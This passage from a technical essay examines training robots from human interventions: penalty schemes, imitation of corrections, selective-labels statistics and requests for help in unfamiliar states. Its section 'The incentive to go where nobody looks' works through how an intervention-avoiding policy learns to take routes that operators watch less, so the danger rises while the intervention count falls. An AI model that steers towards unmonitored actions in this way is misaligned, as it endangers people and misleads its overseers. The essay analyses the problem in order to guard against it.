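Real people match neither simulation exactly. In the *Q-OIL* study, people tended to step in when progress stalled, not in response to single bad actions. Relative to the best action available, the robot's action at the moment of takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with a simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress as they did with real people. The ranking agreed less well when the simulated supervisor reacted to single bad actions. Six methods is a small test, but if people do behave this way, a robot that hesitates at a harmless doorway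 may collect more penalties than one that passes a parked van too fast.

*Res-HIL* (2026) partly allows for late human reactions by spreading the penalty over the last few steps before an intervention, with the largest share on the final step. It also penalizes only the first few interventions in each run, so that penalties don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task. This limit is reasonable for teaching a robot hand, but a hazard that usually comes late in a run may then bring no penalty.

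Under this penalty, every reward is either −1 or 0, so the highest possible total is zero. If nobody intervenes in a dangerous state or later in the run, that state gets the same total as a safe one.

### Copying the correction

Imitation is the older approach. In its simplest form, a policy learns to predict what an expert did in each state the expert visited. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that one mistake can take the agent to a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another. If the policy errs in a fraction ε of the expert's states and the penalty at each step is at most 1, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the difference can reach 10.

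Their method, DAgger, lets the learner drive, and an expert labels every state it visits with the action the expert would have taken. Training adds these labels to all the earlier data, and the retrained learner drives again. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner visits and u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert handles everything afterwards. With u = 5, the limit falls from 10 to 0.5. But u depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A delivery robot can recover from a wobble but not from rolling under a lorry. If a single mistake can ruin all 100 steps, the limit is back at 10, so the guarantee is weakest for the mistakes that matter most to safety.

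DAgger is also hard for the human expert. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer badly when the car does not respond to them, so labels given while the learner is in control may be poor. In their version, the person watches, takes the wheel when the car enters an unsafe state, and drives it back to safety. Training uses only the actions recorded while the person had control. They warn in a footnote that this doesn't suit settings where people can't quickly recognize and react to danger.

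If nobody takes over in a dangerous state, HG-DAgger records nothing there, and the policy keeps whatever behaviour it learned from the original demonstrations and from corrections in similar states. This is better than avoidance training, which would give the state the top score, but the danger remains. Many developers also add the agent's own successful runs to the training data, which turns an unnoticed near miss into an example to copy.

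Kelly and colleagues tested an imitation-trained policy in familiar and unfamiliar positions. The policy drove a simulated car between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road, after training on 10,000 expert actions and up to 2,000 more from each of five rounds of takeovers. It had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in positions that resembled its training data, and 7.5 when it started in positions where its several networks disagreed strongly, a sign of unfamiliarity. The unfamiliar positions were probably harder in themselves, because an expert tends to stay out of risky spots, so lack of practice doesn't explain all of the twelvefold difference.

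### Many ways to avoid an intervention

An avoidance policy may not learn what it is supposed to do even from a perfectly attentive supervisor. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) works out how much an intervention signal leaves undetermined about the intended behavior.

To illustrate their argument, suppose that each morning a delivery robot can deliver through the park, deliver along the main road, or stay in the depot. A policy is three shares that add up to 100%, so we can draw every possible policy as a point in a triangle. The corners are policies that always do the same thing, and the other points are mixtures. Suppose an operator steps in on a fifth of the main-road trips and never otherwise. The intervention rate is 0.2 times the main-road share, so it is zero for every policy that never takes the main road. Those policies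 fill one whole side of the triangle, from "always the park" to "always the depot". Such a side, or a single corner, is called a *face*.

A real robot has far more than three options, so Pronovost and colleagues describe a policy by its visitation pattern, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The intervention rate is

I = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

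where d is that share and φ is the chance that the supervisor intervenes when the agent takes action a in state s. The rate is a weighted average, as it was in the triangle. The policies with the lowest rate therefore always form a face of the whole set of possible patterns.

The size of the face depends on when the supervisor intervenes. Only one pattern remains if the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action, but nearly everything remains if the supervisor blocks only one bad action in one state. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the gap in true performance between the best and worst policies on the face. In the triangle, the park policy delivers every parcel and the depot policy delivers none, yet nothing in the intervention log distinguishes them.

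Some other source of information has to choose between them. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a policy from the face is right for every task. The learning algorithm in RLIF adds a small bonus for varied actions, which in effect means it has no preference about the task. Pronovost and colleagues propose keeping close to the policy the developer already had, called the prior policy or π₀, which usually comes from copying demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, gives each step the score

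−φ(s, a) − ω × D(π, π₀)

where D grows as the new policy's action probabilities move away from the prior's, and ω sets how much that matters. They usually set ω very low, at 0.001 in many of their tests, so the prior mainly decides between policies that interventions leave equal.

Both methods were tested on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the agent fires engines to set a spacecraft down on a landing pad. A simulated supervisor stopped the run whenever the craft descended too fast near the ground. The policy trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground, since the supervisor intervened only near it, while the policy trained with RIFT landed.

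In other tests, the simulated supervisor consulted a near-perfect player and stepped in when the agent's action was worse than the best one by more than a set threshold. As Pronovost and colleagues raised the threshold, making interventions rarer and less informative, the avoidance-only policies got worse, while RIFT still improved on the prior. They also tested supervisors that were late, inattentive or jumpy, with the following success rates.

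| Simulated supervisor | Avoidance only (RLIF) | Avoidance plus prior (RIFT) |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Steps in 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Steps in 20 steps late | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Steps in 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Stops 90% of runs needlessly | 0.67 | 0.91 |
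| Stops 99% of runs needlessly | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The avoidance-only figures are uncertain by up to 0.27 either way, so the rise from 0.27 to 0.35 between 8 and 20 steps is probably noise. The collapse at 32 steps is clear. By then the penalty applies to actions that had little to do with the trouble.

Two features of RIFT's tests limit how far its encouraging results apply to distracted human supervisors. First, all the supervisors were simulated. Pronovost and colleagues preferred this because they could control the supervisor exactly, and they leave real people to future work. Second, the simulated supervisors missed at random, with the same chance at every step that called for a stop. If a supervisor misses 80% of such steps, every penalty shrinks to a fifth of its size on average, and the ranking of the policies stays the same. Human misses vary with the hazard. People catch nearly every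 kerb but hardly any wet metal covers, and such uneven misses can change the ranking.

The prior can't make up for every gap in the interventions. When the simulated supervisor watched only the craft's horizontal motion, its interventions didn't cover the danger of hitting the ground, and some of the RIFT policies crashed.

### The incentive to go where nobody looks

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a customer by two routes. Route 1 runs along a busy street that the operator watches closely. Route 2 uses back lanes, where the operator is usually watching another robot.

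| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dangerous encounter per trip | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Share of those encounters the operator catches | 90% | 10% |
| Expected penalty per trip | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Interventions per 1,000 trips | 9 | 5 |
| Dangers nobody catches per 1,000 trips | 1 | 45 |

A policy trained only to avoid interventions will choose Route 2, which is five times as dangerous. The penalty for a route is its danger multiplied by the chance that somebody catches the danger, so the policy takes the more dangerous route whenever the ratio of catch rates exceeds the ratio of dangers. Here those ratios are 9 and 5. A company that tracks interventions would see them fall by 44% and conclude the robot had become safer.

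This is a derivation from the reward rule with invented numbers, not an experimental result. It assumes that the robot can choose its route and that the routes are otherwise equal, including in speed. It also assumes that the log holds enough trips on both routes for training to estimate their penalties, which at these rates means thousands of trips, and that the operator's habits don't change when the robot moves to the back lanes.

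The most important assumption is that harm itself brings no penalty. If the company also penalizes recorded accidents, the result can reverse. Let x be the average accident penalty for each uncaught danger. The expected penalty is 0.009 + 0.001x for Route 1 and 0.005 + 0.045x for Route 2, so the policy chooses Route 1, the safer route, once x exceeds about 0.09. If an accident is penalized as heavily as an intervention, this happens when more than about one in eleven uncaught dangers ends in a recorded accident. If it is penalized a hundred times as heavily, about one in 1,100 is enough. A heavy accident penalty is therefore a remedy, at least for hazards that cause accidents often enough to appear in the data.

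Keeping the new policy close to a prior policy weakens the incentive but doesn't reverse it. For a single choice like this one, the RIFT score is highest when the policy picks each route with probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−penalty/ω). If the prior splits its trips evenly, the new policy takes Route 2 on 60% of trips when ω is 0.01 and on 98% when ω is 0.001.

Training the robot to copy corrections creates no such incentive, because nobody corrects its choice of route. But the operator still watches Route 1 more closely, which affects what the robot learns. In 1,000 trips on each route, the operator would show it how to handle nine of Route 1's ten dangers but only five of Route 2's fifty.

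### What happens over several rounds

Developers usually deploy the new policy, collect more interventions and train again, so each policy affects the data used to train the next one.

Suppose the robot splits its first 1,000 trips evenly between the two routes. On average, the log gains seven interventions, and 23 dangers go uncaught. After retraining, the robot takes Route 2 every time. The next 1,000 trips produce five interventions, 45 uncaught dangers and no data from Route 1. The old Route 1 labels stay in the log, but if the council digs up that street next month, the log won't show it. The trend reverses only if somebody starts watching the back lanes properly, which would raise the penalties there and move the policy back towards Route 1.

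A milder bias arises even when supervision is even, because the policy affects which states are visited. Ross and colleagues note that the first few policies may visit states that no longer matter once the policy improves. Kelly and colleagues therefore started from a policy already trained on demonstrations, since an untrained one would spend its time in places a competent driver never goes. They collected fewer corrections in their last round because the car had learned to avoid trouble.

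Old labels still help keep the policy from drifting back into old mistakes. In *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a driving model did best when a fifth of its training examples came from takeovers and the rest from the original demonstrations, and worst when all of them came from takeovers.

Even so, this loop extends coverage along the policy's own path, because each round collects labels in the states the current policy visits, which are the ones that matter for that policy. DAgger has a similar mathematical guarantee that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a low error rate in the states it visits, provided some policy could have done well on all the data. Experiments in *AutoIntervene* (2026) also support the idea. Two rounds of interventions at the robot's own failures raised average success on seven tasks by 49.1 percentage points, and improved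 the robot more than additional complete demonstrations did.

Repeated rounds of data collection can correct common failures but are less reliable for rare or unnoticed ones. DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert labels every state the learner visits, whereas human supervisors label only the moments when they step in. If they don't recognize a danger in the first round, they will see it the same way in later rounds along the same path. The guarantee also covers only average error, so a policy with an error rate of one in a thousand could be wrong every time in a state that takes up a thousandth of its steps.

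### Returning to familiar ground

Some recent methods change what the supervisor does during a takeover. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *RaC* that ordinary corrections continue the task from wherever the robot went wrong, which teaches it little about recovering. In their simulated assembly task, ordinary interventions contained about three frames of correction for each frame of recovery, rising to ten in later rounds. They asked operators to do both in every takeover, first bringing the robot back to a familiar position and then completing the current step. An overlay on the operator's camera view shows where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations, so the operator knows which positions are familiar.

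Hu and colleagues tested this with a two-armed robot that has to pick up a hanger, fit it into both sides of a shirt's collar and hang the shirt on a rail. After training on five hours of data, the robot succeeded in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system from another laboratory needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75% on a similar task. With 60 trials, the robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 87%, so the two systems performed about equally well, and the main result is that the robot needed much less data.

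The method works by giving the robot more attempts. If each try at the collar succeeds 60% of the time and the tries are independent, at least one of three tries succeeds 94% of the time. This suits mistakes the robot can undo, but not ones like rolling off a kerb into traffic.

They also end the run as soon as an intervention is over. If the robot carried on, it would reach the later steps from a position the operator had set up, and the operator might then correct it in situations it would seldom reach alone. Ending the run gives the operator more time for the early steps, which all the later ones depend on. In simulation, policies improved faster when runs ended this way than when they continued.

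The rule limits coverage, because a hazard in the fifth step of a job gets no labels until the robot can complete the first four steps unaided. Hu and colleagues also add every fully successful unaided run to the training examples, so the robot is trained to copy any near misses in those runs.

Avoidance training requires more care in how runs end. Pronovost and colleagues found that if the learning algorithm treats a stop as the true end of a run, the policy learns to avoid stops even when the penalty is zero, because a stop cuts off all the reward it could have received later. Success collapsed in that test, so they record a stop as an interruption and let the algorithm estimate what would have followed.

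### The second before a takeover

Human supervisors react late, so the most useful moment to learn from is often just before the takeover, when there is no expert action to copy. Gao and colleagues' driving model writes a short sentence about what it should do, then plans a path. For the 2.5 seconds after a takeover, they train both the sentence and the path to match the expert. For the one second before it, they train only the sentence, for example to say that the car must stop now to avoid a collision. The path tends to follow the sentence, so the car reacts earlier.

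They ran three rounds in a driving simulator, each with about 40,000 frames of takeovers and 10,000 frames from the second before each takeover. In tests on 220 separate routes, the model's driving score, which combines distance completed with rule-breaking, rose from 84.79 to 89.72. The share of routes it finished in time without a violation rose from 64.8% to 73.7%. The average time to collision with vehicles and other road users ahead rose from 7.23 to 8.08 seconds.

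In the first round, training on takeovers alone raised the average time to collision to 7.56 seconds. Rewording the expert's sentences to sound more urgent made almost no difference, but adding the second before each takeover to the training data raised the average to 7.99 seconds. This is good evidence that part of an intervention's value lies in moments that the usual rule would label as fine.

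Time to collision improved almost entirely in the first round, and the driving score rose less with each round. Gao and colleagues think that the expert, a rule-based program with access to everything in the simulator, reacts to things the model's single front camera can't show. More corrections of that kind can't teach the model much.

The expert took over only when the car failed to slow behind another vehicle, was less than a second from a collision, or was stuck in traffic. It watched constantly, so supervision of those situations was close to perfect, but no other danger triggered a takeover. The success rate rose from 52% to 64% of routes on merging, from 85% to 92% on emergency braking, and from 78% to 85% on traffic signs. None of the triggers concerns signs, so some of the training carried over. Success on giving way stayed at 50%. Scores for that skill change in steps of ten points,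 which suggests that they are based on about ten routes, too few to show whether the lack of a trigger for giving way was the reason.

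## What statistical corrections can recover

More intervention data won't fill a gap if the same people keep missing the same dangers. But statisticians have long worked with incomplete data, so a developer might hope to calculate what is missing from the log. The closest parallel comes from the criminal courts.

When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later learns whether they came back and whether they committed another crime, but nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this pattern. It matters because many courts now consult statistical risk scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), by Liu, Raji and colleagues, cites a 2019 count in which over 60% of the US population lived in jurisdictions that use them. A score trained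 on released defendants is based only on people a judge thought safe enough to release.

A supervisor deciding whether to intervene is like a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant. We see what the agent would have done only if the supervisor lets it continue, just as we see what a defendant would have done only if the judge releases them. This makes unnecessary interventions hard to identify.

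The comparison with bail breaks down in several places. A judge rules on every defendant, but an operator watching eight robots makes no ruling on most of what they do, and the log doesn't show whether the operator saw no problem or was looking elsewhere. Courts record when a released defendant fails to appear, but there is usually no record of danger when a robot slides to a halt just short of traffic. Defendants also keep arriving whatever the judge decided in the last case, whereas stopping a robot halfway through a delivery changes everything it would have met afterwards, and retraining changes what it meets next month. Methods designed for bail assume a steady stream of separate cases, which an intervention log does not provide.

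An intervention log therefore has two kinds of gap: outcomes of actions that people stopped, and dangers in actions that they let through.

### Counting rare labels more than once

A pollster who reaches only one in ten young people can count each young respondent ten times. *Inverse-probability weighting* applies the same idea to a log by counting each label 1/q times, where q is the probability that the dangerous encounter would get a label. For the delivery robot, q is w × r, the chance that somebody was watching and reacted in time. We assume for now that the developer knows q exactly.

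| Hazard | Chance of a label (q) | Expected labels | Weight (1/q) | Estimated encounters, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb drop | 0.855 | 171 | 1.17 | 200 |
| Child stepping out between cars | 0.27 | 1.08 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Slippery metal cover | 0.045 | 1.8 | 22 | 40 |
| Glass door at night | 0.08 | 2.4 | 12.5 | 30 |
| Level crossing | – | 0 | – | 0 ÷ 0 |

On average, this correction recovers every encounter the robot had. But a real log contains a whole number of labels, and each label at a metal cover counts 22 times. The true number of dangerous encounters in 1,000 hours is 40, but there is a 16% chance that the log has no such labels, which gives an estimate of zero. There is a 30% chance of one label (an estimate of 22), a 27% chance of two (44), a 16% chance of three (67), and about a 10% chance of four or more (at least 89).

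Small errors in q can also distort the estimate badly when q is small. Suppose the log has two labels at metal covers, and the developer believes that watching operators catch 5% of these dangers when they really catch 3%. The developer's estimate is 44 when it should be 74. At kerbs, the same two-point error, 95% instead of 93%, changes the estimate only from 204 to 200.

The level crossing has no labels and had zero probability of getting one, so a weighted estimate of its danger is zero divided by zero. Any level of danger is consistent with that result, so reweighting cannot recover the true level.

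### Two conditions that tend to fail

Weighting requires *overlap*, meaning that every kind of case the agent will meet in use must have had some chance of being labelled. It also requires that labelling depend only on features the log records, so that among cases that look the same in the data, the chance of a label doesn't depend on how dangerous the case was. When this second condition fails, the data are *missing not at random*.

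For example, suppose a robot approaches 100 metal covers that look identical in its log. Twenty are wet and will make it slip. The operator remembers that it rained that morning, which the log doesn't record, and stops the robot at ten of the wet ones. The robot crosses the other 90 and slips on ten. Weighting those 90 crossings to represent all 100 gives an estimate of about 11 slips per hundred, but without the operator there would have been 20. The estimate is too low because the operator prevented half of the slips using information the developer doesn't have. Collecting more data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 20.

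De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain why overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption here, even if the log records everything relevant. The people who decide which outcomes become visible are trying to predict those same outcomes. When the prediction is easy, they all decide alike, and the outcome never appears. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so the data can't show how they would behave on bail. Interventions have this problem with both obvious and hidden dangers. Every operator stops a robot that is rolling towards a lorry, so no log shows whether it would have braked by itself. If a danger gives no visible sign, nobody steps in and it gets no danger label.

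Hidden information is just as common, since supervisors hear and remember things and know the neighbourhood. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, and notes that existing methods for training on selectively observed data assumed there were none. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, measured the effect on 10,459 home loans whose repayment was known. They simulated ten loan officers who relied partly on a factor missing from the data, then hid the outcomes of the loans those officers refused. Classifiers trained with inverse-probability weights did about as well as classifiers with no correction. Chen and colleagues built the hidden factor from the part of repayment that the recorded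 features couldn't predict, which made the test hard on weighting by design, but an operator's private knowledge is also useful because it helps predict what the recorded features can't.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in missing outcomes with the experts' own judgment wherever the experts nearly always agree. They tested this on records of the first call about each of 47,305 children to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county learns whether a child was later placed outside the home only if a call worker opened an investigation. When a call had less than a 5% chance of being investigated, the researchers entered "no placement" as its outcome. This made little difference on the real data because few calls were that clear-cut. They also used partly artificial data, constructed so that the workers' confident dismissals were correct. On that data,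 a model trained only on observed outcomes made large errors on the dismissed calls, and the ordinary test set didn't reveal them.

For interventions, treating agreement among operators as correct works in only one direction. If every operator stops the robot at a certain kerb, it is sensible to treat the kerb as dangerous, but the same rule marks a dangerous metal cover as safe if no operator ever stops the robot there. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave misconceptions shared among experts to future work, but these matter most for coverage.

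A decision-maker can also create overlap deliberately. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studied a simplified lender who learns about borrowers only by lending. If the lender values later profits less than earlier ones, the best rule may eventually stop lending, which also ends the learning. If all future profits count equally, the best rule always keeps some chance of lending, whatever the evidence so far. A robot company can't let its robots roll towards traffic even one time in a hundred to gather data, but it can randomly choose which recordings to review. If reviewers watch a random fifth of the night-time recordings, each danger they find at a glass door counts five times, and that weight is exact because the company set the sampling rate. The company still needs a separate estimate of the reviewers' own r.

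### Supervisors who disagree

Where courts assign cases more or less at random, differences in judges' strictness can be used to evaluate an algorithm. Lakkaraju and colleagues did this with a method called contraction. To compare an algorithm with a strict judge, they start from the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, all of whom have known outcomes. They count the defendants the algorithm rates riskiest as detained until its release rate matches the strict judge's, then compare the two failure rates. A robot company could test a veto model the same way on the runs of the operator who intervenes least.

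Chen and colleagues use several supervisors to narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose a company assigns operators to robots at random and wants to know how often a robot would hit a dog in its path if nobody intervened.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters the operator stops | 10% | 30% |
| Encounters that run on and end in contact | 8% | 10% |
| Possible rate of contact with no interventions | 8–18% | 10–40% |

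The lower end of each range is the contact rate if every stop was needless, and the upper end is the rate if every stop prevented contact. Because the assignment was random, both operators faced the same mix of dogs, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, between 10% and 18%. Operator B's data help narrow the estimate, even though B stops the robot more often and at the wrong moments.

Getting a single number requires a further assumption, which is roughly that whatever the log leaves out doesn't make operators differ most in the cases where contact is most likely. This holds if the log records everything that matters, or if all operators respond to the hidden information in the same way, but Chen and colleagues think such restrictions are often too strong in practice. In their loan experiment, training a classifier against the worst case in the range beat the single-number method even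 when the assumption was true, probably because the single number depends on a ratio that is hard to estimate. The advantage over uncorrected training grew as the hidden factor influenced the loan officers more.

A randomized trial can do better still, because comparing two groups cancels out the unknown number of real dangers. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) explains a result by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that applies when two groups of people make live decisions, one with AI assistance and one without. Suppose a company randomly assigns risky moments to operators working alone or with a veto model. Per 1,000 moments, the unassisted operators let through 20 accidents and the assisted ones 12. Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 were really dangerous, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both groups, so the assisted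 operators must have stopped about eight more real dangers. If they made 30 more stops in all, about 22 of the extra stops were needless.

The result assumes that an outcome depends only on whether the action went ahead, not on who allowed it or what they decided about other actions. That assumption is doubtful for a delivery robot, since a stop at one kerb changes when it reaches the next. The comparison also counts only the harms that the company records.

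### Ranges instead of answers

A veto model that has never run live is harder to grade. D'Amour met this problem while consulting for a small-loans company. Repayment records showed who was right when the algorithm was stricter than the loan officers, but there were no records for loans that the algorithm would have made and the officers had refused. The width of the range of possible outcomes is therefore proportional to the share of cases that people refused and the algorithm would accept. Suppose operators stopped 100 of 1,000 robot actions and a veto model would have allowed 20 of those 100. Allowing those 20 could have caused anywhere from zero to 20 accidents. A company can therefore use an intervention log to grade a veto model that is stricter than its supervisors, but not the more permissive kind it will want if it is trying to reduce interruptions.

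Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, find the same divide in a different problem, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The data determine the answer when there is overlap and labels are missing at random, but only a range of possible answers when nothing restricts the selection. Even with only a range, if the data show that the current yes-or-no rule is not among the best available, Liu, Molinari and Velez can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels turn out to be.

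More records of the same kind don't narrow these ranges. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which only a quarter of cases have known outcomes, half of them good and half bad. One predictor calls every case good and another calls every case bad, so each is wrong on half of the known cases. If all the hidden cases are good, the first predictor is wrong on 12.5% of the population and the second on 87.5%. If all the hidden cases are bad, these error rates are reversed.

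Mansouri narrows the range by limiting how different the hidden cases may be. A number Γ (gamma) caps the ratio between the odds of a bad outcome in hidden cases and in known ones. Suppose the robot touches the dog in 10% of the encounters that operators let run, or odds of 1 to 9. If Γ is 2, the rate in the encounters they stopped must lie between about 5% and 18%. If Γ is 10, it may be anywhere from 1% to 53%. The data can't show which Γ is right, so it has to come from knowledge of the field or from extra outcomes. Γ should probably be large for interventions, because operators try to stop the worst cases.

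Extra outcomes help most where the permitted range is wide and knowing the outcome would greatly change the size of the error. Mansouri tested this on loans with known repayments by hiding some outcomes and then revealing them in order of these two criteria. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, while revealing them at random removed 16%. A company with many unwatched recordings and few reviewers could use the same criteria to choose which recordings to review. The method doesn't help with actions that a supervisor blocked, because those have no outcome to reveal.

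Ranges also help with repeated retraining. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a lender whose model has one parameter. Increasing it raises one group's score and lowers another's. Every applicant would repay, and nine in ten belong to the second group, so the best value is zero. At any higher value, the lender accepts only the first group and sees all of them repay. A single round of retraining then moves the parameter to its maximum, as far as possible from the best value.

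The correction keeps the refused applicants in the training data, gives each a range for the chance of repayment, and trains against roughly the worst case. The retrained model then stays within a limited distance of the one that complete data would have produced, and the limit shrinks as the ranges narrow or fewer cases go unlabelled. In a simulated lending market, it performed almost as well as a model trained on complete labels. But the lender had a record of every refused applicant, whereas the robot has no record of a state it never visits, so the method can't give that state a range.

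### Asking experts what would have happened

After a cardiac arrest, many patients stay in a coma, and doctors and families may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken. Older prediction models often counted these deaths as bad outcomes, so they mostly learned to predict when doctors stop treatment. A veto model trained on raw interventions makes the same mistake by learning when people object.

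Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, had records of 2,497 such patients, including 1,429 whose outcome was hidden by a treatment decision or another fatal complication. For each of these 1,429, three to five experts independently read a summary and estimated the chance of recovery had treatment continued, choosing one of seven bands from "no chance" to "more likely than not". Shen and colleagues trained neural networks that followed these estimates to different degrees. The networks that followed them more closely also gave more weight to the known bad outcomes.

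| Training | Ranking of patients with known outcomes (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | Squared error on the same patients | Average distance from the experts on the other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate pull towards the experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong pull towards the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

All three do equally well on ranking, a common way to score such models. But on the patients whose outcomes nobody saw, the first differs from the experts by 41 percentage points on average, and the last by 5.

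The last model isn't necessarily the best, because it got close to the experts partly by predicting a low chance of recovery for nearly everyone. That included patients who did recover, which is why its squared error more than tripled. The experts may also be wrong, and if they share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment, the model will reproduce it. Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as a record of expert belief, not as the truth. A robot company could likewise show several reviewers the seconds before each stop and ask how likely harm was. This would give the company a useful second opinion on interventions, but it would take a lot of the reviewers' time and reveal nothing about dangers that they can't see either.

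### Estimating how much is missing

Some statistical methods estimate how much the data have missed overall, without addressing individual cases. Each is implicitly about the process that produced the data.

The simplest correction is the *rule of three*. If an event has probability p on each trial, the chance of not seeing it in n trials is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. So after n trials without the event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. A thousand deliveries without an accident suggest an accident rate below 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 deliveries without an accident.

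The limit applies only to what is recorded in the log. Suppose the robot heads for 40 wet metal covers and no operator steps in. The rule of three puts the rate of interventions below 3/40, or 7.5%. But operators catch only 4.5% of the dangers at these covers, so the limit on the rate of danger is 7.5 ÷ 4.5, or 167%, which means all 40 could have been dangerous. Similarly, a thousand deliveries without an accident in a dry summer limit only the estimated accident rate for dry summers.

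*Good–Turing estimation* approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. The reasoning is that if we removed one observation at random, this is the chance that its kind would vanish from the data.

A typical log for the delivery robot has 176 labels: 171 for kerbs, two for metal covers, two for glass doors and one for a child. Only the child appears once, so the estimated chance that the next label will be of a new kind is 1/176, or about 0.6%. This estimate applies only to labels, and 36% of the dangerous encounters went unlabelled. If a fifth kind of hazard made up a third of all encounters and no operator could recognize it, the estimate would still be 0.6%.

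The figure is also fragile. One more child label would reduce the estimate to zero, because no kind of hazard would then have exactly one label. The estimate depends on what the developer counts as a kind, too. If the developer treated "kerb drop" as a separate kind for each street, many kinds would have only one label and the estimate would jump.

*Capture–recapture* comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose two reviewers check the same recordings separately. One finds 60 hazards, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's hazards, so presumably found half of all hazards, which makes the estimated total 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. Together they found 80, so about 20 remain unfound.

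This assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated, which is unlikely because hazards vary so much in how visible they are. Suppose there are really 200 hazards, 25 that anyone would spot and 175 that are hard to see. The first reviewer finds a fifth of the hard ones and the second finds a seventh. On average, their lists will have 60 and 50 entries with 30 in common, as before, so the estimate is still 100. Adding a thousand hazards that neither reviewer can see wouldn't change the estimate either.

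Reviewers who use different evidence give a better estimate because they are less likely to miss the same dangers. One could watch the video while the other reads the wheel-speed data, where a slip on wet metal is obvious. The overlap between their findings would also show how often the operators had missed each kind of danger, which is the r that weighting needs. But both reviewers would only have data from streets where the robot has already driven, and none of those has a level crossing.

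## Caution and requests for help in unfamiliar states

We can't calculate from the log how dangerous a level crossing is. But when the robot reaches one, its software could still detect that nothing in the training data resembles it, and then stop the robot, slow it down or call an operator. In the labelling formula, that would raise w, the chance that somebody is watching, to nearly 1 just when a new hazard appears, without anyone having to watch the uneventful hours before it.

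Saunders and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an agent could save human time by requesting help only when it is about to enter an unfamiliar state. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person could take a break while the agent moved around rooms it had already visited, and come back when it was about to enter a new one. If the agent can wait, as a coding assistant usually can, nobody has to be on call, because the software blocks any action that might lead to an unfamiliar state and a person reviews it later.

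Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can't undo its mistakes but can ask a mentor what to do. They proved that, in general, any method either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is learnable, which roughly means simple enough to predict from past answers, the rate of questions and the extra risk compared with the mentor can both shrink towards zero over time. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), counts a state as familiar if it is close to one the agent has already asked about. In practice, the hard part is measuring "close" from camera images.

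### Detecting that a state is new

One common way to detect unfamiliar states is to use an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Training pushes all the networks towards the same answer where examples are dense. Their answers can differ more elsewhere, so a wide spread suggests an unfamiliar state.

Suppose a company trains five veto models on the delivery robot's log and calls the operator whenever the standard deviation of their danger scores exceeds 0.1. These scores are invented:

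| State | Danger scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oddly shaped kerb | 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Level crossing | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

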